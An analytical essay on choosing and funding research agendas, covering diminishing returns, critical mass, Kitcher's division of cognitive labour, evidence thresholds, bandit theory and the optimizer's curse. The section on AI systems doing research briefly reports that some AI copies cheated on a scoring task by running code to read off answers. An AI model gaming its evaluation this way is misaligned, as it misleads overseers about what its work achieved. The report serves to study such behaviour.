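The evidence that returns diminish is stronger than the evidence that they diminish logarithmically. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) supports the first claim but not the second, since many other curves also flatten as they rise. The usual explanation for the logarithm, that people pick the low-hanging fruit first, requires opportunities to vary over many powers of ten. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that a model that starts from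 this premise largely "assumes the conclusion".

The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that how fast marginal value falls depends on how opportunities are distributed. Suppose that a funder takes the best opportunities first, and that the amount of money that can be spent at or above a given cost-effectiveness x is proportional to x to the power −α. Marginal value then falls in proportion to total spending to the power −η, where η = 1/α. When η is 1, value is logarithmic in spending, and doubling spending halves marginal value. The more mediocre opportunities there are relative to good ones, the larger α is and the more slowly marginal value falls. Open Philanthropy treats its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, citing Cotton-Barratt's model, but it set η at 0.375 for GiveWell, so doubling spending cuts marginal value by only 23%. In the comments,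 Cotton-Barratt still favoured his own model for the difficulty of research breakthroughs, but thought the gentler curve might suit research funding, since there could be a great deal of mediocre research to fund.

The choice of curve can decide which agenda a newcomer should join. If A and B keep the totals and staff numbers in the table, but value grows with the square root of n, as Wagner-Döbler's count suggests for young fields, the next researcher should join A. On a square-root curve marginal value is always half the average, so it is 13.3 in A and 12.8 in B. Everything observable about the two agendas today is the same as before, so B's earlier advantage at the margin came entirely from the assumption that A's curve had flattened out more than B's.

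### Benefits that come in steps

All these curves are smooth, but some benefits don't vary smoothly. In *Better Vaguely Right than Precisely Wrong in Effective Altruism*, Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer (2023) object that effective altruists assess charities as if benefits varied continuously with the scale of the work. They argue that when benefits come in steps instead, marginal reasoning misleads people.

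Suppose a research team needs five people to run its experiments, and each of them could do 10 units of good in another job. With five members the team produces 100 units, and with four or fewer it produces nothing. The marginal value of a third or fourth member is therefore zero, and anyone who looks only at that figure will go elsewhere. A sixth member would also add nothing. These marginal values don't show that the full team averages 20 units per person, twice what each could do elsewhere.

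Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that people should use expected marginal value, because they rarely know where the step is. If the critical size is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each of the first ten people has a 1 in 10 chance of completing the team and so adds 10 units in expectation, which makes expected total value rise in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt's single problem works the same way, since his smooth curve describes uncertainty about where one very large step is. The reply is also convincing for a field of several hundred people in many teams, where one more person is likely to bring some team up to its critical size.

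It is less convincing for a small agenda whose critical size people know. Suppose the team needs exactly five people, nobody has joined yet, and each of the five candidates thinks each of the others is 50% likely to join. The chance that all four others join is then 1 in 16, so the fifth person's expected contribution is 6.25 units. That is less than the 10 units available elsewhere, so all five sensibly stay away and together produce 50 units instead of 100. If each thought the others were 90% likely to join, the expected contribution would be 66 units and they would all join. Both expected values are correct, but they depend on what each person expects the others to do, and people who think the others are unlikely to join will stay away themselves.

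A funder who can hire all five together doesn't have this problem, because they can compare the team's 20 units per person with the 10 available elsewhere. So the objection applies to evaluating one researcher when the real choice concerns five, but the funder should still compare the team with alternative uses. Advocates who think a very small agenda needs a critical mass should therefore ask for a whole team and defend its value, since the case for one more person may be poor even when the case for five is good.

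### Staffing the weaker approach

So far we have assumed that the value of each agenda depends only on its own staff. When several approaches aim at the same goal, the value of working on one also depends on how likely the others are to reach that goal first. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) showed that a community may then do best to put some of its members on an approach that every member thinks is inferior.

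His example is a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build physical models. They all agree that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. But only model building would have revealed this molecule's structure, and the chemists never find it. Although each of them chose the more promising method, the group failed to hedge by having some of them build models.

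Suppose ten chemists are available, and n of them working on the photographs would succeed with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ). This probability never exceeds 60%, and each additional chemist halves the remaining gap to that limit. For model building, the probability is 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ), which is half as high for a team of the same size. Assume for now that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

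| On photographs | On models | Photographs succeed | Models succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 0% | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 59.9% | 15.0% | 65.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 59.5% | 26.3% | 70.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 70.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 58.1% | 29.1% | 70.3% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The tenth person on the photographs adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the community's chance of success. If that person switches to models, the chance rises by 6 points. The chance is highest, at 71%, when six people work on the photographs and four on models. Model building remains the worse method throughout, and anyone who had to back only one should back the photographs. But four of the ten are right to work on models, even if they still think the photographs are the better method.

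Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The chance of success is then the sum of their separate chances, and a split of six and four (or five and five) reaches 87%. At the other extreme, if model building can succeed only where the photographs would have succeeded too, the four people on models add nothing. The six-four split then gives 59.1%, slightly less than putting everyone on the photographs. A portfolio argument, including the ones people make for agent foundations, therefore needs a reason to think that the neglected approach could work where the popular one fails, and showing that the two approaches differ is not enough.

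The argument also depends on returns diminishing quickly. Kitcher writes a method's chance of success with n people working on it as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the highest chance the method could reach and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If there are N people in all, and p is p₁ for the better method and p₂ for the worse, the best number to put on the better one is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. The community should divide only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. In the example, where each person closes half the remaining distance to p, ten people should divide even if one method is hundreds of times less promising than the other. If each person closed only 5% of the distance, all ten should work on the photographs, because that method would still be far from its maximum chance of success. Critics and defenders of a neglected agenda may agree about its promise and disagree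 only about how crowded the main approach has become.

Kitcher suggests that vanity may lead some chemists to volunteer for the inferior method when high-mindedness does not. Suppose that whoever discovers the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. An ambitious chemist then divides each method's chance of success by the number of people using it, and joins the less crowded method if its result is higher. Comparing these averages is the wrong calculation for the community, but in the example it leads seven chemists to use the better method and three the inferior one. Under Kitcher's assumption that only one method can succeed, this split gives the community an 86% chance of success, compared with 87% for the best possible split.

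This fails when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher's other curve rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. If a method needs ten people to reach its full potential, the first adds 2.8% of it, the fifth and sixth add 14.8% each, and the tenth adds 2.8%. A researcher who left the photographs alone would gain little, so in a large community nobody switches first. Kitcher suggests that the heads of laboratories can help, since a director who switches brings a whole group along. A funder who hires five people at once solves the same problem.

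The model assumes that the chemists have equal talent, share one goal and know both curves. Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes a population of "mavericks" and "followers", in which the mavericks stimulate the followers to produce more, so that in many fields a mixture does best. In both models, a researcher's contribution depends on what everyone else is doing, which a ranking of approaches by promise leaves out.

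### When AI systems do research

Since 2026, "everyone else" has included AI systems that propose and test ideas. These systems can raise or lower the marginal value of a human researcher, as the logarithmic curve shows. Suppose AI systems join agenda B's nine researchers and raise its total value from 230 to 451. If they do this by making each person ten times as productive, the value is 100 ln(1+10n), and the marginal value of another person rises slightly, from 10 to 11. If they instead do the same work as 81 extra researchers, the total is still 451, but the marginal value of another person falls to 1.1. Nobody could tell from the agenda's output which had happened, because the total is the same in both cases.

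The clearest evidence of replacement comes from problems where a computer can score the answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how well a weak AI model can train a stronger one, which stands in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score runs from 0, if the strong model is no better than its teacher, to 1, if it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. A third human trying the same kind of ideas would have added very little.

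The winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model with its production training system. Some copies also found ways to cheat, such as running the code in a coding task to read off the answers, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Anthropic concludes that the main limit on alignment research could become checking results rather than coming up with ideas. Within the same agenda, that would lower the marginal value of people's skill at generating ideas and raise the marginal value of their skill at checking results.

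The copies had Kitcher's problem as well. When Anthropic gave them no separate starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Giving each copy a vague hint was enough to get them to try different ideas. So people may be able to create diversity among AI researchers with little effort, without anyone having to devote a career to an unfashionable method.

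A larger experiment followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems search for training methods that reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the humans. The 30 runs that started from the humans' ideas performed about as well as 30 runs in which the AI systems chose their own direction.

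The humans had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so the contest overstates the difference in ability. But price and volume matter as much as ability to a funder, and the AI systems were far ahead on both. Chen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and people still had to choose and validate the benchmarks.

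For work that has no such score, David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) predicts the opposite effect on human researchers. Africa thinks the hard part of alignment research is turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter, and that AI systems would not take this over within 18 months of March 2026. As carrying out a plan takes less effort, people who can choose good plans get more done, so good judgement becomes more valuable. Africa recommends no longer funding people mainly to implement other people's ideas. The finding that human-set directions made no difference counts against this view for problems that already have benchmarks, but it doesn't test the view on the problems Africa has in mind, where part of the work is deciding what a benchmark should measure.

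Economists would say the disagreement is about whether human and AI work are substitutes or complements. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) argues for complements using a model of economics research, in which cheaper analysis leads teams to take on broader studies, and a broader study makes an expert's contribution worth more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which concerns research on AI itself, separates two effects of better AI. The same hardware produces more research, which makes the tasks only humans can do scarcer and more valuable, but the share of such tasks also shrinks. A human's marginal value can therefore rise for years and then drop when AI systems learn the last tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses several bottlenecks, including the possibility that progress depends mostly on computing power for experiments.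 In that case, neither another person nor another AI researcher will add much until somebody buys more computing power.

These effects can differ between agendas, so they can change which one a newcomer should join. If AI systems did as much work in B as 81 extra researchers, while A's work remained entirely human, another person would add 1.1 units in B and 5 in A. The next researcher should then join A, even though B's total value would have almost doubled.

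## Why "worth pursuing" usually needs less evidence than "top priority"

The examples so far gave each agenda an exact value. Nobody has such numbers for real research, so it matters how much evidence each claim needs. Showing that an agenda is worth pursuing usually takes less evidence than showing that it is the top priority, for five reasons. The reasons rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one reason may still have to accept the others.

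### What logic settles

If the top-priority agenda always clears the funding bar, and so is worth pursuing, then any agenda is at least as likely to be worth pursuing as to be the top priority, whatever the evidence. Evidence that makes someone 90% sure that an agenda is the top priority should therefore make them at least 90% sure that it is worth pursuing. But evidence that makes them 90% sure it is worth pursuing could still leave them less sure that it is the top priority.

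This step assumes only that the comparison set includes whatever the money would otherwise buy. It doesn't establish how far apart the probabilities are. They differ by the chance that the agenda clears the bar without ranking first. If the bar is so high that only the best agenda could clear it, the two probabilities are equal.

### Twenty agendas that look alike

Suppose a funder knows of 20 agendas and, before studying them, has no reason to prefer any of them. Suppose also that the bar for "worth pursuing" lies at the median, so ten agendas clear it. The odds that a given agenda is the best are 1 to 19, and the odds that it clears the bar are 1 to 1.

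To update these odds, the funder multiplies them by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To reach those odds, the funder needs evidence with a ratio of 9 if the starting odds are 1 to 1, but 171 if they are 1 to 19.

The second figure is 19 times the first, but reaching it doesn't take 19 times as many pieces of evidence, because the strengths of independent pieces multiply. Suppose a favourable report from a reviewer is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two such reports make it 90% likely that the agenda clears the bar. The claim that the agenda is the best needs five reports to reach 90%, since four bring it only to 81%.

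The same reports are seldom enough to support both claims, though. If two favourable reports show that the agenda probably clears the bar, but not by how much, the chance that it is the best rises only from 5% to 9%. Even if it were certain to clear the bar, that chance would be only 10%, because nine other agendas clear it too.

A higher bar makes the weaker claim harder to support:

| Agendas that clear the bar, out of 20 | Starting odds that a given one does | Evidence needed for 90% |
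|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 3 | 27 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | 81 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 19 | 171 to 1 |

In the last row the two claims are the same. If the bar stays at the median, a longer list makes only the stronger claim harder to show. With 100 agendas, someone would need evidence of 891 to 1 to show that an agenda is the best, but still only 9 to 1 to show that it clears the bar.

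This assumes that the agendas look equally promising at the start, which people who work in a field rarely believe. Someone who has already narrowed them to three needs evidence of only 18 to 1. But whatever they used to rule out the other seventeen was also evidence, and an outsider may reasonably want to see it.

### Measuring a small lead

Now suppose people can measure an agenda's worth only roughly. Each observation, such as one reviewer's careful estimate, has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n observations has a standard error of 1/√n. The bar for "worth pursuing" is 0, the agenda's true worth is 1.0, and each of its 19 rivals has a true worth of 0.8.

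Suppose also that the standard error must be at most half the gap between the agenda's true value and whatever it is compared with, so that the estimate falls on the wrong side at most 2.3% of the time. The gap to the bar is 1.0, so the standard error can be at most 0.5, which takes 4 observations. The gap to a rival is only 0.2, so the standard error of the difference can be at most 0.1. Because both values are uncertain, that takes 200 observations of each agenda, or 4,000 for all 20.

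| Change from the bar test | Multiplies the work by | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| The gap is 0.2 instead of 1.0 | 25 | 100 |
| The rival's value is uncertain too | 2 | 200 |
| There are 20 agendas to measure instead of one | 20 | 4,000 |

The largest factor, 25, comes from assuming that the rivals are so close in value to the agenda. If they were worth 0.5 each, the ranking would take 640 observations, and if they were worth 0, it would take 160. The factor of 2 depends on knowing the bar exactly. A funder who has to estimate the bar from a marginal project needs 8 observations of the agenda and 8 of that project. The ranking then takes 250 times as many observations as the bar test, instead of 1,000.

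Measuring every agenda equally often also wastes observations, because the leader takes part in all 19 comparisons and each rival in only one. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) derives the best way to divide observations among options. In this example, that means 536 observations for the leader and 123 for each rival, about 2,870 in all. The ranking still needs about 720 times as many observations as the bar test. Nobody knows in advance which agenda is the leader, so the method starts with rough estimates and adjusts the shares as results come in.

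In another respect, 4,000 observations is too few. With 200 observations of each agenda, each of the 19 comparisons has a 2.3% chance of favoring the wrong agenda, so there is about a 19% chance that at least one rival will score higher than the best agenda. Reducing that risk to the 2.3% of the bar test would take more than 8,000 observations in total. With only 4 observations of each agenda, which is plenty for the bar test, the best agenda scores highest about one time in ten.

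Similar arithmetic applies in medicine. Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers researchers who want to know whether a treatment works and whether it works better in one group of patients than in another. The estimated difference between the groups has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. If the difference is half the average effect, the researchers need 16 times as many patients to measure it equally well. They need 4 times as many if it is as large as the average effect, and no extra patients if it is twice as large. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When such trials do detect a difference, they overestimate it by a factor of more than three on average.

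A funder may not need to know which agenda leads by 0.2. Backing a rival by mistake would lose 0.2 units of value, while rejecting the agenda for an alternative that only just meets the bar would lose 1.0. Ranking the rivals takes more evidence when they are closer in value, but the ranking also matters less.

### What theorems about sampling add

Mathematicians have studied these two tasks without assuming any particular way of dividing the observations. They imagine a row of slot machines, called arms, each with an unknown average payout. A player learns about an arm only by pulling it, and each pull gives a noisy result. One task is to find the arm with the highest average, and the other is to find an arm whose average exceeds a known threshold.

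*Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) studies the threshold task. One motivating case is a drug trial with too few patients to find the best dose, so doctors look for one that works well enough. When the player must be nearly certain of the answer, the number of pulls depends mainly on how far the good arms lie from the threshold, and halving that distance quadruples it. How close the good arms are to one another hardly matters, because the player makes an "absolute comparison, not the relative comparison". In a search for the best arm, near-ties are what drive up the number of pulls.

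A smaller term in their own guarantee becomes infinite if two arms are exactly tied. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, give a method whose guarantee avoids this problem when several tied arms lie above the threshold. They also point out that a player could treat the threshold as one more rival with a known value and search for the best. This works, but it wastes pulls on unnecessary comparisons. It is a mathematical form of the economist's earlier objection. One can turn a question about the bar into a question about rivals, but answering it that way takes more evidence.

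The number of arms also matters. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) explains that a player who wants to certify that an arm is the best, or even close to the best, has to pull every arm at least once, because an untried arm might be far better than all the others. A player who only wants to find an arm above a threshold can ignore most of the arms. If m of n arms are above the threshold, finding k of them takes a number of pulls proportional to kn/m. With 20 agendas and ten above the bar, a funder who picks just two at random has a 76% chance of including a good one. Someone defending a particular agenda has an even easier task, since they only need to test that one.

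Katz-Samuels and Jamieson show how much evidence certification can require, using a *New Yorker* cartoon contest with 9,061 captions. They used readers' votes to simulate a search for a caption that a large share of readers would find funny. A standard method needed several million votes to certify even a caption whose share was within about 32 percentage points of the best.

The rule about pulling every arm applies only to certified answers. A player can settle on a nearly best arm long before anyone could prove that it is one, and in the caption contest a method designed for this settled on one far sooner than the standard method did. An agenda's defenders may therefore be right that it is the best without being able to show it. That may be enough for a researcher choosing a career, but it is less useful to a funder who has to decide between several equally confident groups.

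Showing that nothing clears the bar also takes a lot of evidence. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, studied how to test whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. The same reasoning applies to testing whether the highest is above one. If some option is past the threshold, the best plan is to concentrate almost all the observations on the one furthest past it. If none is, every option needs testing. A critic who says that nothing in a field deserves funding therefore has much more to show than someone who defends one agenda in it. However, the plan for the positive case assumes that one already knows which option to test, and the paper also proves that any even-handed method has to try each option a certain number of times.

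Ordinary statistics has the same requirement. To find a margin of error for one country's rank in a league table of school results, *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difference between that country and every other. If, of 20 countries, three are clearly better than that country and five are clearly worse, its rank is somewhere between 4th and 15th. To tell whether the country meets a fixed standard, its own average score would be enough.

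Some rankings are more precise. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues found that conclusions about which developed countries do best and worst at reading, maths and science are fairly robust. They could also rank the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States quite precisely by how far children's incomes depend on their parents'. The rankings were much less informative when they included all commuting zones, or compared counties or smaller areas. Research agendas seem closer to these less informative rankings, since there are many agendas and the data on each are poor.

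Funders often care about more than one quality, such as how much an agenda would reduce risk and how soon. Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto (2025), in *Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback*, extend the threshold task to several criteria, each with its own minimum. The main term in the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of criteria, so adding a few makes little difference. Their example is a factory manager who keeps every machine that earns more than it costs to run, without working out which is the most efficient.

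These theorems assume that the player can pull an arm as often as needed, that each pull is independent of the last, and that the arm's average never changes. None of these assumptions holds for a research agenda. Nobody can rerun an agenda to see how else it might have gone. Reviewers read the same papers and talk to each other, so the fortieth opinion may add little to the first four, and an error they all share will not average out. The agenda's value also changes as people join it or solve its easier problems. The theorems therefore don't establish that a funder needs literally 4 opinions for one claim and 4,000 for the other.

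Part of the argument holds even without repeated sampling. People still need more precise estimates to detect a lead of 0.2 than a lead of 1.0, and they need to know something about every rival before they can say that one agenda beats them all. If observations are scarce and errors do not average out, people may be unable to get the precision they need. More money for evaluation would then not settle the ranking, though a rough estimate might still show that an agenda is well above the bar.

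### The winner looks too good

People usually find the best agenda by estimating the value of each one and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the highest estimate will on average be too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. An agenda can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and overestimation usually plays some part.

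The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, takes three lines:

1. The option that looks best can't be worth more than the option that is best. So the first option's estimate exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the true value of the second.
2. The option that looks best has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the option that is best.
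3. The overestimate of the apparent winner is therefore at least as large as the overestimate of the real one, which is zero on average because nobody selected that option for its estimate.

The error grows with the number of options. If all of them are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the winner is overestimated on average by 0.85 among three options, 1.54 among ten, and about 1.9 among 20. Among 20 equal agendas, noise alone also puts the winner ahead of the runner-up by 0.46 on average, more than twice the real lead of 0.2 in the measurement example.

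The effect is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are equally spaced. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they reported that a simulation error had made the problem look milder than it is. With a spacing of 1, the winner is overestimated by 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and is the right choice 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the winner is the right choice 98% of the time.

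The curse is also weaker when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one development project that all depend on the same guess about whether the technology will work. If that guess is too optimistic, every plan looks better than it should, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. Estimates for alignment agendas may similarly depend on one guess about how soon dangerous AI systems will arrive. A mistake in that guess could leave the ranking intact and still mislead a funder about whether any of the agendas is worth pursuing.

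The option with the highest estimate may well still be the right choice, but people expect too much from it, as Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A reader of the post compared this to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs and is likely to lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Selection can also bias the case for "worth pursuing". Suppose that all 20 agendas are worth 0.5 less than the bar. The one with the highest estimate will still look about 1.4 above it, so anyone who picks the winner and then cites its score makes a poor case even for the weaker claim. A funder who approves every agenda that seems to clear the bar has a milder version of the problem. If all 20 agendas lie exactly at the bar, about half will seem to clear it, and their estimates will be 0.8 too high on average, compared with 1.9 for the single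 winner. Only someone who chose the agenda before seeing any estimates avoids the bias altogether. The argument from selection therefore supports "worth pursuing" most strongly when its defenders didn't choose their agenda for its high score.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of agendas vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, one should keep half of an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1, a fifth if the error's standard deviation is 2, and four fifths if it is 0.5. A speculative agenda with an estimate of 3 and an error of 2 then scores 0.6, while a better-understood one with an estimate of 1 and an error of 0.5 scores 0.8 and moves ahead. If all the errors are equally large, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the order.

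Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the expectations and the sizes of the errors. In a field with no record of how earlier estimates turned out, these may be guesses too. Instead of looking for the highest value, he proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error without falling below it. With the minimum at 0, the speculative agenda can tolerate an error of 1.5 times its stated uncertainty and the better-understood one an error of twice its own, so this method also favours the better-understood agenda.

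### Rivals that nobody has thought of

An agenda can stop being the top priority without anyone learning anything new about it. If it is worth 1.0 and somebody proposes another worth 1.1, it is no longer the top priority. But it is still worth 1.0, and it remains worth pursuing unless the new agenda raises the threshold for that above 1.0.

When funding is limited, better new agendas raise the bar for "worth pursuing". Suppose a funder can pay for only ten of 20 agendas. One better new agenda would displace the leader from first place, but the leader would keep its funding until ten had appeared. The tenth-place agenda would lose its funding to any new agenda that beat it. If ten new agendas appear and are typically as good as the old ones, an agenda picked at random from the funded ten has a 1 in 3 chance of losing its funding, the same as the leader's chance of losing first place. So "worth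 pursuing" is more likely than "top priority" to remain true only if the agenda is comfortably above the bar or its funder has enough money to support the new agendas as well.

Agendas that nobody has yet proposed don't affect the bar for "worth pursuing", because no funder can spend money on them. They don't affect a ranking of the agendas on a stated list either. But people who call an agenda the best approach to a problem often mean that it is better than any alternative, including those not yet proposed, and no amount of work on the known agendas can establish that. If the undiscovered agendas are as numerous and as good as the known ones, the best known agenda has only an even chance of being the best of all.

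## When a ranking is easier to establish than worth

Sometimes it is easier to show that an agenda is the top priority than to show that it is worth pursuing. If the list of rivals leaves out what the money would otherwise buy, an agenda can clearly rank first even though nobody can tell whether it deserves any money. This can happen because the agenda's value is close to the threshold for funding, because its value depends on an unknown number, or because the research might do harm.

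### A clear leader close to the bar

Suppose the pandemic foundation receives 20 applications. Malaria nets would still do 4 units of good per million dollars, the best application would do 4.05, and the other 19 would do 3.05 each. As before, a single reviewer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the foundation wants a standard error of at most half the gap it is measuring.

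The leading application beats malaria nets by only 0.05, so showing that it does requires a standard error of 0.025 or less, which takes 1,600 estimates. It beats each rival by 1, and showing that takes 8 estimates of each application, or 160 in all. The measurement argument for "worth pursuing" now supports "top priority". Even if the foundation wants at most a 2.3% chance that any of the 19 rivals comes out ahead, about 350 estimates are enough.

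In general, with K agendas on the list and a known bar, establishing the ranking takes less work than the bar test when the gap to each rival is more than √(2K) times the gap to the bar. This threshold is 2 for two agendas, about 6 for 20 and about 14 for 100. In the example, the gap to each rival is 20 times the gap to the bar. If the foundation also has to estimate what malaria nets achieve, the bar test takes even more work, requiring 3,200 estimates of the application and 3,200 of the nets.

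The foundation shouldn't pay for either set of estimates, because a wrong choice between the leader and the nets would lose it only 0.05 units. The ranking doesn't help it much either. All the other applications are far below the bar, so it only has to decide whether to fund the leader or buy nets. The ranking is useful to someone who cannot buy nets, such as a fund whose donors restrict it to pandemic research, or a scientist who has already decided to work in the field.

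### An unknown that the agendas share

Two agendas aim to reduce the same existential risk. Each researcher on agenda A removes 0.02% of that risk, and each researcher on agenda B removes 0.01% of it. Each researcher working on some other problem would reduce existential risk by 10 in a million. Nobody knows how large the first risk is, and informed guesses run from 0.1% to 50%.

| Size of the risk | A, per researcher | B, per researcher | Other work, per researcher |
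|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 7% | 14 in a million | 7 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 50% | 100 in a million | 50 in a million | 10 in a million |

A is twice as good as B in every row, so someone can be sure of the ranking without knowing the size of the risk. But A is better than the other work only if the risk is above 5%, and B only if it is above 10%. Two people who agree about the research can therefore disagree about whether either agenda is worth pursuing, and more study of the agendas won't settle the disagreement.

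An estimate by Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, shows how many such unknowns a real case can contain. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) estimated how far a research centre on AI governance reduces existential risk. The rough figures were a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the builder. In that case, the centre would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Sempere's answer was 0.081 percentage points, although these figures multiply to 0.16. Replacing the single figures with ranges raised the answer to 0.52 percentage points.

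Someone comparing the centre with malaria nets needs all the figures, but someone comparing it with another group that hopes to influence DeepMind can ignore the first three, because they affect both groups equally, and ask only which group would improve the outcome more. Sempere also notes, crediting Ozzie Gooen, that relative values may remain stable when people change the unit of value or revise their estimate of the future's size.

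The unknown cancels out of the comparison only if it affects both agendas in the same proportion. Suppose A deals with AI systems that disobey their users and B with users who misuse obedient systems. The ranking then depends on each source's share of the risk rather than on the total, and people disagree about the shares too.

A's defenders can also show that A is worth pursuing without knowing how large the risk is, if the money would otherwise go to a third agenda aimed at the same risk. They need to know the size of the risk only when the realistic alternative is work on something else.

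### The best of a bad lot

The agendas discussed so far all do at least some good. When research may do harm, even the best agenda on a list may be worse than pursuing none of them. Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories. People often believe a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than the available rivals do, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that this method compares only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, one must already believe that the truth is probably among the hypotheses compared.

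Suppose someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese keeps disappearing. They have thought of only three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is almost certainly false, and the likely explanation, a mouse, has not occurred to them. Finnur Dellsén gives this example in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, which defends van Fraassen against several replies.

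Van Fraassen accepts the reply that people have to choose something, but denies that this makes their choice a good one. A walker who must either jump a crevasse or spend a probably fatal night in the open may sensibly jump, even with little chance of getting across. Scientists likewise bet their careers on the best theory available without needing to believe it. A funder is usually better placed than the walker because it can keep its money.

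Peter Lipton replied that one can turn any ranking into an absolute judgement by ranking a hypothesis against its own negation. Dellsén answers that this seldom works for explanations. "There was no burglary" doesn't explain a broken lock and missing valuables, so "there was a burglary" would automatically rank higher, as would almost any other hypothesis that explained them. Lipton's idea works better for projects, because not doing a project is a definite option with consequences. If a funder includes doing nothing among the options, the best option can't be worse than doing nothing. But the funder still has to work out whether doing the project would be better than not doing it, and that may be the hardest comparison to make.

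Lipton also argued that scientists who rank theories reliably must have mostly true background beliefs. Since those beliefs came from earlier rankings, he concluded that scientists must also be good at thinking of true theories. Dellsén replies that people can rank theories correctly by the evidence they have even when that evidence is misleading. Before the 1950s, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over continental drift, so geologists who ranked the theories that way were reasoning well. Reviewers might likewise rank alignment agendas sensibly even when every agenda rests on a mistaken picture of future AI systems.

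Other philosophers have changed the rule instead. Alan Musgrave proposed that an explanation must be good enough as well as the best, and Dellsén objects that nobody has said how good is good enough. For funders, the funding bar sets that standard. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) requires justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations before anyone infers the best one, so the inference comes fairly late in an inquiry. In *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, Iranzo (2001) argues that something other than comparison with rivals justifies belief in an explanation. All three proposals require something that a ranking of the hypotheses people happen to have doesn't provide.

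Dellsén himself suggests a more modest use for the best available hypothesis, as a guide to further research. That is reasonable when the worst likely result is wasted effort. Duerr and Fischer point out that physicists could even be confident in advance of learning something from the Large Hadron Collider, because finding the Higgs particle and ruling it out would both have been highly informative. But if the research itself could cause a disaster, following the best available option may be worse than stopping.

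### Scores that count harm

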